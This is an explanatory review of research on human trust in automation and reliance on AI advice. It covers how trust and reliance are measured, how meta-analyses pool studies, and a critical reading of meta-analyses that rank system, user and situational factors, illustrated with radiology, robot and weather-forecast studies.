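# What shapes trust in automation and reliance on AI advice: the evidence from meta-analyses

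## What trust and reliance are, and how studies measure them

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that a machine will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and an error would do harm. Automation covers any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, from an autopilot to software that reads medical images. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), research on trust in automation began in aviation, banking, manufacturing and the armed forces, and later spread to offices, online services and AI. The practical worry is still largely that people follow machines that are wrong and overrule machines that are right.

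Suppose a radiologist checks a chest scan for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, and sees none. The hospital's AI software has marked the same scan with an orange alert and a heat map over one vessel. One of the two readings is wrong, and the radiologist has to sign a report. More than 30% of patients with an untreated embolism die, but unnecessary blood thinners carry a risk of bleeding.

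Reliance is acting on a system's output or letting the system do the task, as when the radiologist reports an embolism because of the alert. Trust is what the radiologist thinks and feels about the software. A radiologist who distrusts the software may still follow the alert at the end of a long shift, or because missing a clot is a worse error than a false alarm. One who trusts it may overrule it on a particular scan after noticing that the heat map marks a blur caused by the patient's breathing.

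Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked decisions of this kind by 389 radiologists on 117,063 scans at a large academic health system. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's alerts and 97% of its all-clears. They rejected 30% of the alerts in the first year and 12% by the second, though some individuals continued to reject half. The fall may reflect growing trust, but the data come from medical records, the software's logs and staff registries, none of which contains ratings of trust. The paper leaves open whether the radiologists learned that the alerts were usually right or developed automation bias, in which people err because they follow a machine's wrong output or fail to act because it gave no alert.

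### An attitude and a behaviour

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*: the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Earlier writers had used the word for an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of depending on someone. Lee and See sorted these meanings with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a radiologist might believe that her software caught several clots last month (belief), think well of it (attitude), plan to follow its alerts unless something looks odd (intention), and sign a report (behaviour).

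People may trust automation without relying on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Defining trust as the behaviour itself would count all of these influences as trust. People may also rely on a system they distrust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A judge might distrust the program after a bad experience but still base a sentence on its score, for want of an alternative or to share the responsibility. Studies therefore have to measure how closely trust and reliance are related, because a definition cannot settle it.

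Because the definition of trust includes vulnerability, a high trust rating may reflect only a good impression if nothing in the experiment depends on the machine. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, therefore ran a pilot study, which confirmed that people saw some risk in the situations written for the experiments.

### What trust rests on, and whether it fits the machine

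Lee and See name three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable, predictable and capable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. The radiologist's trust might rest on the software's record of good alerts, some understanding of how it finds dark patches in bright vessels, or the knowledge that its makers designed it for this type of scan. Lee and See expect trust with only one basis to be fragile. A user who knows only that past outputs were correct has little to help them interpret the first mistake.

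Calibration, in their terms, is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also define resolution and specificity, which later writers mention less often. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A radiologist has poor resolution if she trusts a program that misses one clot in twenty about as much as one that misses one in four. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right moment. For instance, she might trust the program to detect large clots but not small ones, or trust its output on sharp images but not blurred ones.

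Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, case by case. It is distinct from good calibration and has its own measures. A radiologist may know that a program is right nine times in ten, and trust it to exactly that degree, without knowing whether it is right about a particular scan.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the terms for failures of reliance. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. They illustrate disuse with operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley use a third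 term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, and they argue that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

They trace much disuse to false alarms, and much of the false-alarm problem to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Arithmetic bears them out. Software for finding these lung clots, according to a pooled estimate that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite, detects 88% of the clots and correctly clears 86% of the scans without one. If 100 scans in 1,000 contained a clot, such software would raise 88 correct alerts and 126 false ones. Most of its alerts would be wrong, even though it would be right about nearly nine scans in ten. (The product in the hospital study may well do better.)

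Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, asked why trust varies. They reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers published between January 2002 and June 2013, including only experiments in which people used an automated system to reach a goal. They sorted the findings into three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which exists before any contact with a particular system. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of research on driving, links it to age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, so a driver may trust a self-driving car on an empty road but not when it overtakes in the rain. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust into initial learned trust,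 which a person brings to the first encounter, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use.

If trust explains the radiologists' change of behaviour, dynamic learned trust is the most likely layer, since dispositions are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. The review calls for caution, however, because Hoff and Bashir included studies that measured either trust or "a trust-related behavior", so their 127 studies mix the attitude with the behaviour.

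### Asking people

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, group measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Physiological measures include brain activity and skin conductance. Li and colleagues report that lower skin conductance, a sign of less arousal, goes with more trust. Most of the evidence, though, comes from questionnaires and behaviour.

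The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". The other five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and researchers reverse their scores before averaging all 12. When McGrath and colleagues tested the scale, the trust items and the distrust items formed two related clusters, so a single average may miss some of what the scale measures. The scale also includes "I am familiar with the system", although a person can be familiar with a system and still think it useless.

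Answering twelve questions interrupts a task, so researchers usually ask them at the end. Many use a single question instead. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, for example, participants rated their trust in the system on one five-point item. A review that McGrath and colleagues cite counted 30 scales, besides many single questions. Averaging results across studies therefore combines instruments that may not measure quite the same thing.

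### Watching what people do

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which the person's answer matches the system's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 8 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Its weakness is that people can agree with a system without relying on it. A radiologist who never looked at the software, and who reported no clot on nine scans in ten, would still agree with it on about 90% or more of the scans it marked clear. Agreement of 97% on those scans is therefore weaker evidence of reliance than it looks.

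For alarm systems, it is useful to divide agreement into two responses, which Meyer (2004) distinguished in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alert, and passivity is not acting when the system is silent. Alarm researchers call this passivity "reliance", a narrower use of the word than usual that continues to cause confusion. The airport study *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* shows how to calculate both. Compliance is the percentage of bags flagged by the aid as containing a forbidden item that the screener stops. Passivity is the percentage of unflagged bags that the screener lets through. Calculated the same way, the radiologists' compliance was 84% and their passivity was 97%.

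Both percentages are affected by coincidence, since participants might have made the same choice without the signal. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback* therefore first has participants work without the system, to find how much evidence each person needs before raising an alarm. It then measures compliance by how far a red signal shifts that threshold, and passivity by how far a green signal shifts it.

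Another remedy is to record the person's answer before the advice arrives. In this arrangement, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system, the judge answers, sees the advice, and answers again. The switch fraction is the share of decisions in which the judge changes the first answer. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a procedure with two or more steps that makes such changes visible. The switch fraction depends on whether the denominator is all decisions or only those where the judge's first answer differs from the system's. If they differ on 20 cases in 100 and the judge switches on 10 of those, the switch fraction is 10% of all cases but 50% of the disagreements.

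When someone switches their answer after seeing AI advice, the switch alone doesn't show why they did it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists each graded scans of 223 breasts for suspicion of cancer on a five-step scale. Four weeks later they graded them again, this time with the AI's output and their own first grade in view. They changed the grade in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Each time they changed a grade or their stated confidence in it, they had to pick a reason, and the options separated "trust in AI over initial judgment" from the AI having pointed to something they had overlooked. A trainee who looks again and now sees the lump has used the AI without having to trust its judgment. The study had no group that did the second reading without AI, so some of the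 grades might have changed anyway.

Neither agreement nor switching measures whether the person's final answer was correct. A radiologist who accepts every alert scores 100% on agreement, even when the alerts are wrong.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves as well as whether the person moves at all. The weight of advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

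Suppose a person first estimates 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 110. The weight of advice is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.25, because the person moved a quarter of the way toward the advice. Staying at 100 would give 0, moving to 120 would give 0.5, and adopting 140 would give 1. The final answer is a weighted average of the person's own estimate and the advice, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 (0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 140 = 110).

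The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. It also gives values below 0 when the person moves away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. In the example, a final answer of 90 would give −0.25, and 150 would give 1.25. Researchers have to decide how to handle such cases. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* excluded about 3% of responses because the answers were outside the range and 2% because the advice was identical to the first estimate.

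Averages of this measure can hide differences in how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it outright 30% of the time has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. They had 89 participants repeatedly judge the proportions of blue and orange in a display, with a machine's recommendation between the first and second answers. The most common strategy was a steady compromise. Love and colleagues call the weight of advice a measure of trust, and the airport study uses the same label for compliance, but both are forms of reliance. Someone may give advice little weight because they doubt the adviser, or only because they are confident in their first answer.

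### How a meta-analysis combines studies

A meta-analysis estimates one quantity from many studies. Analysts search for every study of a question, set rules for which to include, convert the results to a common scale and take a weighted average. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022), for example, Bailey, Leon and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 independent datasets, with 17,296 participants. They also asked researchers for unpublished results. Journals tend to prefer striking findings, so an average of published work alone can be too high.

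More precise results get more weight. Each result's weight is the inverse of its sampling variance, which measures how much the result would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the study with new people. Suppose a large study finds an effect of 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, and a small one finds 0.8 with a variance of 0.04. Their weights are 100 and 25, so the pooled effect is (100 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.8) / 125 = 0.32, below the plain average of 0.5.

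That calculation assumes that both studies estimate one true effect. Studies of trust differ in their machines, tasks and participants, so analysts commonly use a random-effects model, which adds an estimate of the variance between studies to each study's own variance. If the variance between studies were 0.1, the two weights would shrink to about 9 and 7, so the small study would count nearly as much as the large one and the pooled effect would rise to 0.46. With only a few studies, the choice of model can change the pooled effect considerably.

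Analysts also look for moderators, which are features of the study, system or user that change the size of an effect. One moderator in Bailey and colleagues' data was the description of the adviser. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a poor adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a good one.

Weights of advice already share a scale, but trust ratings may come from a five-point item in one study and a seven-point questionnaire in another. The standardised mean difference, d, makes them comparable by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. McGrath and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to read a short story in which a medical diagnosis app had performed either well or badly. Average trust was 4.66 after the good version and 2.66 after the bad one.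 The standard deviation was slightly over 1 point in each group, so d = 1.9. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Hedges' g is d corrected for small samples, which tend to exaggerate it. The correction lowers d by about 4% with ten people in each group and by under 1% with 45.

The correlation, r, describes how closely two measures vary together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1. Among people who read about the well-performing app, trust in it correlated at 0.53 with propensity to trust machines, which is a person's general readiness to trust them before encountering this app. Among those who read about the failing app, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.09. Questionnaires with low reliability, meaning they measure inconsistently, pull correlations towards zero. Some analysts correct for this and write the result as ρ. If two questionnaires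 each have a reliability of 0.80, an observed r of 0.30 becomes a ρ of about 0.38.

A formula converts d into r, and with equal groups a d of 1.9 corresponds to an r of about 0.69. This is higher than 0.53, but it doesn't show that performance matters more than propensity, because the two figures come from different kinds of evidence. The d comes from an experiment, which is the better guide to causes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to stories, so the story caused the difference, but the size of the difference depends on how sharply the two stories contrasted. A milder failure would probably have produced a smaller d. The r of 0.53 comes from differences in propensity to trust machines that people brought with them. Such correlational evidence is the better guide to how far naturally occurring differences go together, but something else, such as technical knowledge, could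 have raised both scores.

Pooled results come with two kinds of interval, which readers often confuse. A confidence interval gives the range of values for the average effect that are compatible with the data. A credibility interval gives the estimated range of the true effects across different studies. For example, if 50 studies have an average correlation of 0.30 with a standard error (the uncertainty of that average) of 0.03, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.36. If the true correlations vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.20, the 80% credibility interval runs from 0.04 to 0.56. Four times as many studies of the same kind would halve the width of the confidence interval but leave the credibility interval about the same, because more data do not remove real differences between studies. The credibility interval is more relevant to a hospital buying one particular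 system, and in this example it includes correlations close to zero.

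## How the trust meta-analyses rank system, user and situation

Meta-analyses of trust usually sort its possible causes into features of the system, the user and the situation. In the lung-scan example, the software's error rate is a system feature, the radiologist's attitude to technology is a user feature, and the opinion of colleagues is part of the situation. If one group clearly mattered most, a hospital would know whether to spend its money on better software, training or changes to how its departments work. The best-known ranking, from a 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots, puts system features first, especially performance, and user features last. Later meta-analyses have largely kept the three groups but have not kept this order.

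### Trust in robots

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, wanted to measure what earlier reviews had only described. They had soldiers in mind, and one of their examples is SWORD, a robot sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to act safely.

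Hancock, Billings and colleagues searched library databases, army technical reports and the web, and asked experts in the military, industry and universities for more papers. To be included, a paper had to measure trust in a robot as an outcome, have participants watch or interact with the robot (in person or virtually), and give enough statistics to calculate an effect size. They left out studies of computerised decision aids because robots move about, often look like people or animals, and act at a distance. Their longer version for the US Army, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), reports that of 168 papers, 78 concerned trust in something other than a robot, 42 had no data, 23 did not measure trust as an outcome and 6 lacked the necessary statistics, which left 19.

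Each group of causes has two subgroups. Robot factors cover performance (such as reliability, predictability and false alarms) and attributes (such as type, personality, closeness and human-like looks). Human factors cover abilities (such as expertise) and characteristics (such as personality and propensity to trust). Environmental factors cover team factors (such as culture and communication) and features of the task.

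Some papers reported correlations and others compared groups, so the meta-analysis has two parts, one covering 69 correlations and the other 47 standardised mean differences. A positive figure means more trust.

| Group of factors | Average correlation, r (studies) | Average difference, d (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| Robot | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot: performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
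| Robot: attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Human | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

Hancock and colleagues concluded that the robot, especially its performance, had the largest influence on trust. They found that the environment had a moderate influence and that there was little evidence for an effect of human factors. They welcomed this result because designers can change a robot, but cautioned that the weak result for human factors might reflect a shortage of studies.

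### What the 2011 averages contain

The d of 0.71 for robot performance is based on only two studies, as the authors point out. The Army report lists every result that went into the averages. One study, a doctoral dissertation by Ross (2008), varied reliability. Its nine results range from −0.08 to 1.12 and average 0.71. The other, by Tsui, Desai and Yanco (2010), varied how a robot behaved around bystanders and found that people generally trusted slow movements more than fast ones. Its six results average 0.74. Slow movement is not the same as reliability, so the two averages don't confirm each other, and the experimental evidence that reliability raises trust in robots came from the dissertation alone.

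The 2011 correlation of 0.34 for robot performance is poor evidence that performance matters for trust in robots. It comes from five studies, whose individual correlations run from −0.44 to 0.86. The highest comes from a survey of pilots about cockpit automation, and the next five, from 0.48 to 0.69, come from a study of automation and the detection of deception by Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004). The inclusion rules required studies to be about robots, and neither of these was. The Army report lists the Biros paper twice, once among the studies it pools and once among those it rejects for being about automation. The other three studies have average correlations of −0.44, 0.20 and 0.03, with a mean of −0.07. It would still be very odd if performance had no bearing on trust in robots, and larger bodies of evidence on automation and AI suggest that it does.

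The human factors figure of −0.02 also comes from two studies. One found practically no difference between men and women (0.01). The other found that older adults trusted domestic robots much less than young adults did, with an average d of −0.88. The unweighted average of these two results is −0.44. The gender study would need about 97% of the weight to bring the average to −0.02, and the authors don't explain how it could have that much.

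The minus sign on the age effect is arbitrary. When researchers vary reliability, a positive d means that more reliability brings more trust, but age has no such natural direction. The same finding would have entered the average as +0.88, higher than the figure for robot performance, if the older group's trust had been subtracted from the younger group's. Concluding that human factors had almost no effect therefore hides a large difference in trust between young and old.

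The authors treated nationality, which they count as part of the environment, differently. In one study, Chinese participants trusted a robot more than German participants did (+1.70). In two others, American participants trusted robots more than Chinese participants did (+0.29 and +0.19). All three results entered as positive, whichever group trusted more, so the environmental average of 0.47 partly measures how much nationality matters in either direction. One could also argue that nationality is a feature of the person. If each study counts equally, moving these three results out of the environmental category would cut its average by about half.

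The results also depend on how the studies are weighted. Ross's dissertation alone supplied 26 of the 69 correlations. Fifteen of these concern robot attributes, and they average about zero, which pulls the overall figure for attributes down towards 0.03. Averaging the correlations within each study and then counting every study once gives about 0.28 for robot attributes, 0.25 for robot performance, 0.21 for human factors and 0.07 for the environment. Equal weights are not the right ones, but this fairly mild change of method removes the gap between robot performance and both robot attributes and human factors.

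Several results from the same participants are also not independent evidence. Newer work often handles this with multilevel models, which separate variation within a study from variation between studies. *A Meta Analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human Robot Interaction* uses this approach, and it too found a positive overall effect of the factors researchers investigated.

The overall figures, 0.26 and 0.71, are also higher than each of the figures for robot, human and environment, so they cannot be averages of the three categories. This can happen if each study counts once in the overall figure but again in every category it covers, because a study with weak results then lowers the figures for several categories. Hancock and colleagues do not say whether this is the reason.

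### How much the 2011 studies disagree

According to the article's text, the confidence interval for the correlation between environmental factors and trust includes zero, but the table gives 0.02 to 0.20. The interval for human factors, 0.00 to 0.19, just touches zero. These details matter little by themselves, since the average environmental correlation of 0.11 is weak either way.

The spread between studies is a bigger concern. The authors report a residual variance, which is the variance left over after subtracting what chance would produce. For all correlations together it is 0.13, and its square root, 0.36, estimates the standard deviation of the true correlations. An 80% credibility interval extends about 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the average:

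0.26 ± 1.28 × 0.36 = −0.20 to 0.72.

A factor from this literature might have a strong positive relationship with trust, no relationship, or a modest negative one. This range is to be expected, because the average combines factors as different as reliability, politeness, nationality and attitudes to robots.

For robot performance, the residual variance is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.65. The same calculation gives an interval from −0.49 to 1.17, whose upper end is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. With five studies whose results vary this much, neither the average nor the spread can be estimated with any precision.

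Such disagreement should also widen the confidence intervals if the aim is to generalize beyond these ten studies. A rough standard error for the average is the square root of the observed variance divided by the number of studies. For all factors, this is √(0.14/10) = 0.12, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49, compared with the published 0.21 to 0.31. For robot performance, the rough interval is −0.23 to 0.91, compared with the published 0.25 to 0.43. For human factors, it is −0.19 to 0.37. These rough intervals overlap so much that the correlations can't be used to rank the categories.

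The evidence from the group comparisons is stronger. By the same method, the interval for robot factors is 0.40 to 0.94, so we can be fairly confident that changing the robot changes how much people say they trust it. The interval for the environment is 0.07 to 0.87. Even the narrower published intervals for robot and environment overlap (0.48 to 0.85 and 0.23 to 0.71).

Nearly all of the studies measured trust once, with a questionnaire, after a single encounter. The Army report, unlike the journal article, cautions that the participants never had to make themselves vulnerable to a robot and only answered whether they would trust one. It calls the data "only weakly diagnostic" of what soldiers do in the field.

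### Automation, and the return of the user

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) extended the 2011 work on robots to all kinds of automation, and several of the same researchers took part. Its purpose, according to an earlier report with the same main title, was to compare the findings for automation with those for robots. It used more data than the 2011 work, with 164 group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies.

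The average effect of all factors was g = 0.48 and r = 0.34. The averages were g = 0.53 and r = 0.41 for features of the automation, and g = 0.49 and r = 0.16 for features of the person. Too few studies had examined the environment to pool their results, although it had ranked second in the robot experiments.

In the group comparisons, the figure for human factors rose from −0.02 for robots to 0.49 for automation five years later, almost equal to the figure for the machine. The rise presumably reflects the larger collection of studies more than a change in how much people's characteristics matter, because the earlier figure came from only one comparison of the sexes and one study of age.

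The correlations are still much higher for the machine (0.41) than for the person (0.16). The size of that gap depends on the type of study, however, because the group comparisons give nearly equal results for the two. When converted to correlations with the formula r = d / √(d² + 4), which assumes groups of equal size, the g of 0.53 for automation becomes about 0.26 and the g of 0.49 for the person becomes about 0.24.

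Group comparisons are better evidence of causes than correlations are when researchers assign the factor at random, as they can with reliability. They cannot assign a participant's age or sex, so a difference between older and younger participants is as open to other explanations as any correlation. The older participants may have had less experience with computers, for example. Researchers can assign some human factors, such as training, but a pooled figure for "human factors" may combine randomised and unrandomised comparisons.

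*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) built on the 2011 analysis of trust in robots, adding ten more years of studies. It found factors in all three categories that significantly influenced trust, including human factors, which had shown only a weak effect in 2011. Its new model keeps the three categories, with "environment" renamed "context", and includes more factors in each.

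### Trust in AI

Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, applied the system, user and situation categories to AI, using 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. All three categories significantly predicted trust, as did many individual factors, including reliability and anthropomorphism. Kaplan and colleagues stress that some of these factors have no bearing on how well the AI performs.

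"Significant" here means only that chance alone would be unlikely to produce the result, not that the categories matter equally or that any of them matters much. Hancock (2021), one of the paper's four authors, explained in *Trust in AI*, a talk to a US National Academies workshop, that the team accepted only journal articles and conference papers, which may favour striking results. The team also excluded participants under 18 and vulnerable groups such as medical patients, so the findings may not apply to a patient deciding whether to believe a diagnosis app. Hancock called the body of rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare" and thought that context and teamwork between people and AI had received the least attention.

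The largest of these meta-analyses is part of a doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025). Yu searched seven databases for work published up to April 2023, found 1,191 records, and kept 104 articles, which contained 120 independent studies and 592 effect sizes. At the last stage of screening, Yu excluded 67 articles, a large number relative to the 104 kept, because they did not report statistics that could be converted into correlations. Yu also left out unpublished work and papers in languages other than English, and the search ended before research on generative AI such as ChatGPT had become common.

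Yu splits the 2011 meta-analysis's environmental category into task (for example, its risk and complexity) and context (for example, leadership and social influence). More importantly, Yu calculates an average corrected correlation (ρ) for each factor but not for whole categories, so it doesn't combine age and attitudes into one figure for the human category.

The strongest factor in each of Yu's four groups was:

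- among features of the person, a favourable attitude towards technology (ρ = 0.65);
- in the wider context, social influence, meaning a belief that important others think one should use the AI (0.57);
- among features of the AI, the quality of the information it gives (0.37);
- among features of the task, whether an AI or a human performs it (0.28).

The estimate for the AI's performance was 0.24, with a confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.30. Taken at face value, these results nearly reverse the 2011 ranking, with the user's attitudes and the people around them at the top and performance well below.

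There are good reasons not to take the figure for attitude towards technology at face value. It comes from eight results, and its 80% credibility interval runs from 0.18 to 1.11, which again includes impossible values above 1. Someone who agrees that they like new technology, and then agrees that they trust an AI product, may also be expressing much the same opinion twice. Correcting for unreliable questionnaires does not remove this overlap, and it raises the correlation further.

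The average for performance differed by type of study, at 0.36 in 38 correlational results and 0.15 in 29 experimental ones. Yu counts perceived ease of use and expected usefulness as performance, along with accuracy and consistency. In a survey, "performance" can therefore be the respondent's own opinion of the AI, which is already close to trust, whereas in an experiment the researcher can change what the AI actually does. The confidence intervals for the two averages do not overlap (0.25 to 0.47 and 0.09 to 0.20), although Yu's formal test found no significant difference between the two types of study. For experience with AI, the gap is wider (0.47 against 0.09) and significant.

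An experimental correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a d of about 0.30, less than half the 0.71 that Hancock and colleagues reported for robot performance. The smaller estimate is based on 29 results and theirs on two studies, so it is probably the better guide to how much performance has changed trust in a typical experiment. This does not mean that performance matters little in use.

### Why the ranking depends on what researchers chose to vary

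An effect size depends partly on which conditions the researcher chose to compare. Suppose that trust, on a seven-point scale, rises by half a point for every ten percentage points of reliability, and that ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point. An experimenter who compares a robot that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time will find a d of 0.5. One who compares 90% with 60% will find a d of 1.5, even though reliability affects trust in the same way in both experiments.

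This makes comparisons between categories hard to interpret. There is no common unit for comparing a fall in reliability from 90% to 60% with an age difference of 40 years, or with the difference between a fast robot and a slow one. If experimenters tend to compare good machines with very bad ones, so that participants notice the difference, system factors will rank highest. If they recruit only students, age will appear not to matter.

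Correlations similarly depend on how much the systems in a sample vary. In this example, the same rule links trust to reliability, and everything else that affects trust adds a standard deviation of one point. If the systems differ in reliability by a standard deviation of ten percentage points, reliability will correlate with trust at 0.45. If they differ by only two points, the correlation will be 0.10. If everyone uses the same system, reliability cannot correlate with trust, however much people care about it, and all the variation will come from users and situations.

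A category's average also depends on which of its factors researchers studied most. In Yu's data, attitude towards technology correlates with trust at 0.65 and age at −0.01. Six studies of age and two of attitude would give "human factors" an average of about 0.16, and reversing those numbers would raise it to about 0.48. Much of the apparent renewed importance of user factors may come from researchers shifting from recording gender to measuring attitudes towards technology.

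Even the borders between the categories are partly a matter of judgment. The 2011 Army report lists workload under human abilities, while Yu (2025) puts cognitive load under task complexity. A strong effect of workload would therefore count as a human factor in the first and a situational one in the second.

A ranking can still make sense for a particular decision, where the range of each factor is known. A hospital choosing between two programs with error rates of 10% and 12% may find that trust varies more between its radiologists than between the programs. If the error rates are 10% and 40%, the choice of program will probably matter more.

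All five meta-analyses measure how much people trust a system, not how well that trust is calibrated. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that designers can use the findings to elicit "higher or lower levels of trust, as they require", and Hancock warned the workshop that their model could be used to increase trust even in malevolent systems. When better performance raises trust, the extra trust has some basis in what the machine can do. But when two radiologists trust the same program to different degrees because one likes technology more, at most one of them can be well calibrated. A large effect of users' attitudes would therefore mean that many people trust the system too much or too little.

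## How reliability and errors move trust and use

Users who start with too much or too little trust in a system can correct their trust by watching the system work. They see some outcomes, estimate how often the system is right, adjust their trust to match, and then follow the system more or less often. Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, a radiologist who overrules an alert may not learn for weeks whether the patient had a clot.

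### From outcomes to behaviour

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) measured most of these steps in two experiments with 208 and 163 students. The students advised an imaginary school that had to close if at least six inches of snow fell. On each trial, they read a forecast, rated their trust in it from 1 to 6, decided whether the school should close, learned how much snow fell, and rated their trust again. The forecasts pointed to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% for others. Everyone saw ten forecasts from each of two invented services, one of which also showed the weather data behind its predictions.

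In the first experiment, the errors came from the ordinary unpredictability of weather. Participants estimated the error rate fairly well. Those with the 70% reliable forecasts put it at 32% on average, close to the true 30%, and those with the 90% reliable forecasts put it at 16% instead of 10%. Ratings of trust before each outcome hardly differed between the groups, but overall trust at the end of a block was about a third of a point higher with the better forecasts. Behaviour differed only slightly, with participants following about 90% of the more reliable forecasts and about 85% of the less reliable ones.

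Short considers 85% dependence too high for a forecast that is right 70% of the time, on the grounds that use should be proportional to reliability. That standard is sensible for trust but poor for behaviour, because someone with no other information does best to follow such a forecast every time. Following it on a random 70% of days and doing the opposite on the rest lowers accuracy from 70% to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Following a 90% reliable forecast on a random 90% of days and doing the opposite on the rest lowers accuracy to 82%. This may be why participants with the better forecasts made fewer correct decisions than they would have made by always following them. They departed from a forecast mostly when it was close to six inches. The wrong forecasts were indeed among the close ones, but nothing on the screen showed which they were.

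The second experiment attributed the errors to faulty calculation. The weather data now matched the snow that fell, so a careful participant could catch a bad forecast. Across both experiments, higher reliability raised trust, use and accuracy, but participants still tended to follow the better forecasts less than they should have.

Ten forecasts give people little to learn from, since the two groups differed by only two errors per block. People adjust slowly even with more experience. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes a maritime simulation by Hutchinson and colleagues in which an aid classified vessels with 60% or 90% reliability. Participants under-used the aid at first and were slow to change their responses.

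### When an aid is worse than none

An aid is usually said to begin helping at 70% reliability. This figure comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), who collected experiments on diagnostic aids, which report whether something is present, such as an engine fault or a weapon in a bag. Every experiment included a comparison condition without the aid, and participants could also see the raw information and knew or learned that the aid made mistakes.

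Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain how Wickens and Dixon derived the figure. Wickens and Dixon scored each of 35 comparisons 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from experiments with several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). Rein and colleagues report that the line is based on 16 studies, while Schuler reports 20.

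The scoring is crude. A score of 0 means only that a study found no significant difference, and a small study can easily miss an effect that a large one would detect. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with standardised mean differences, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. It predicts a large benefit from an aid that is right 80% of the time (d = 1.05) and a modest loss from one that is right 60% of the time (d = −0.37). But the confidence interval for the crossing point runs from 39% to 72%, and reliability explains only 24% of the variation in benefit.

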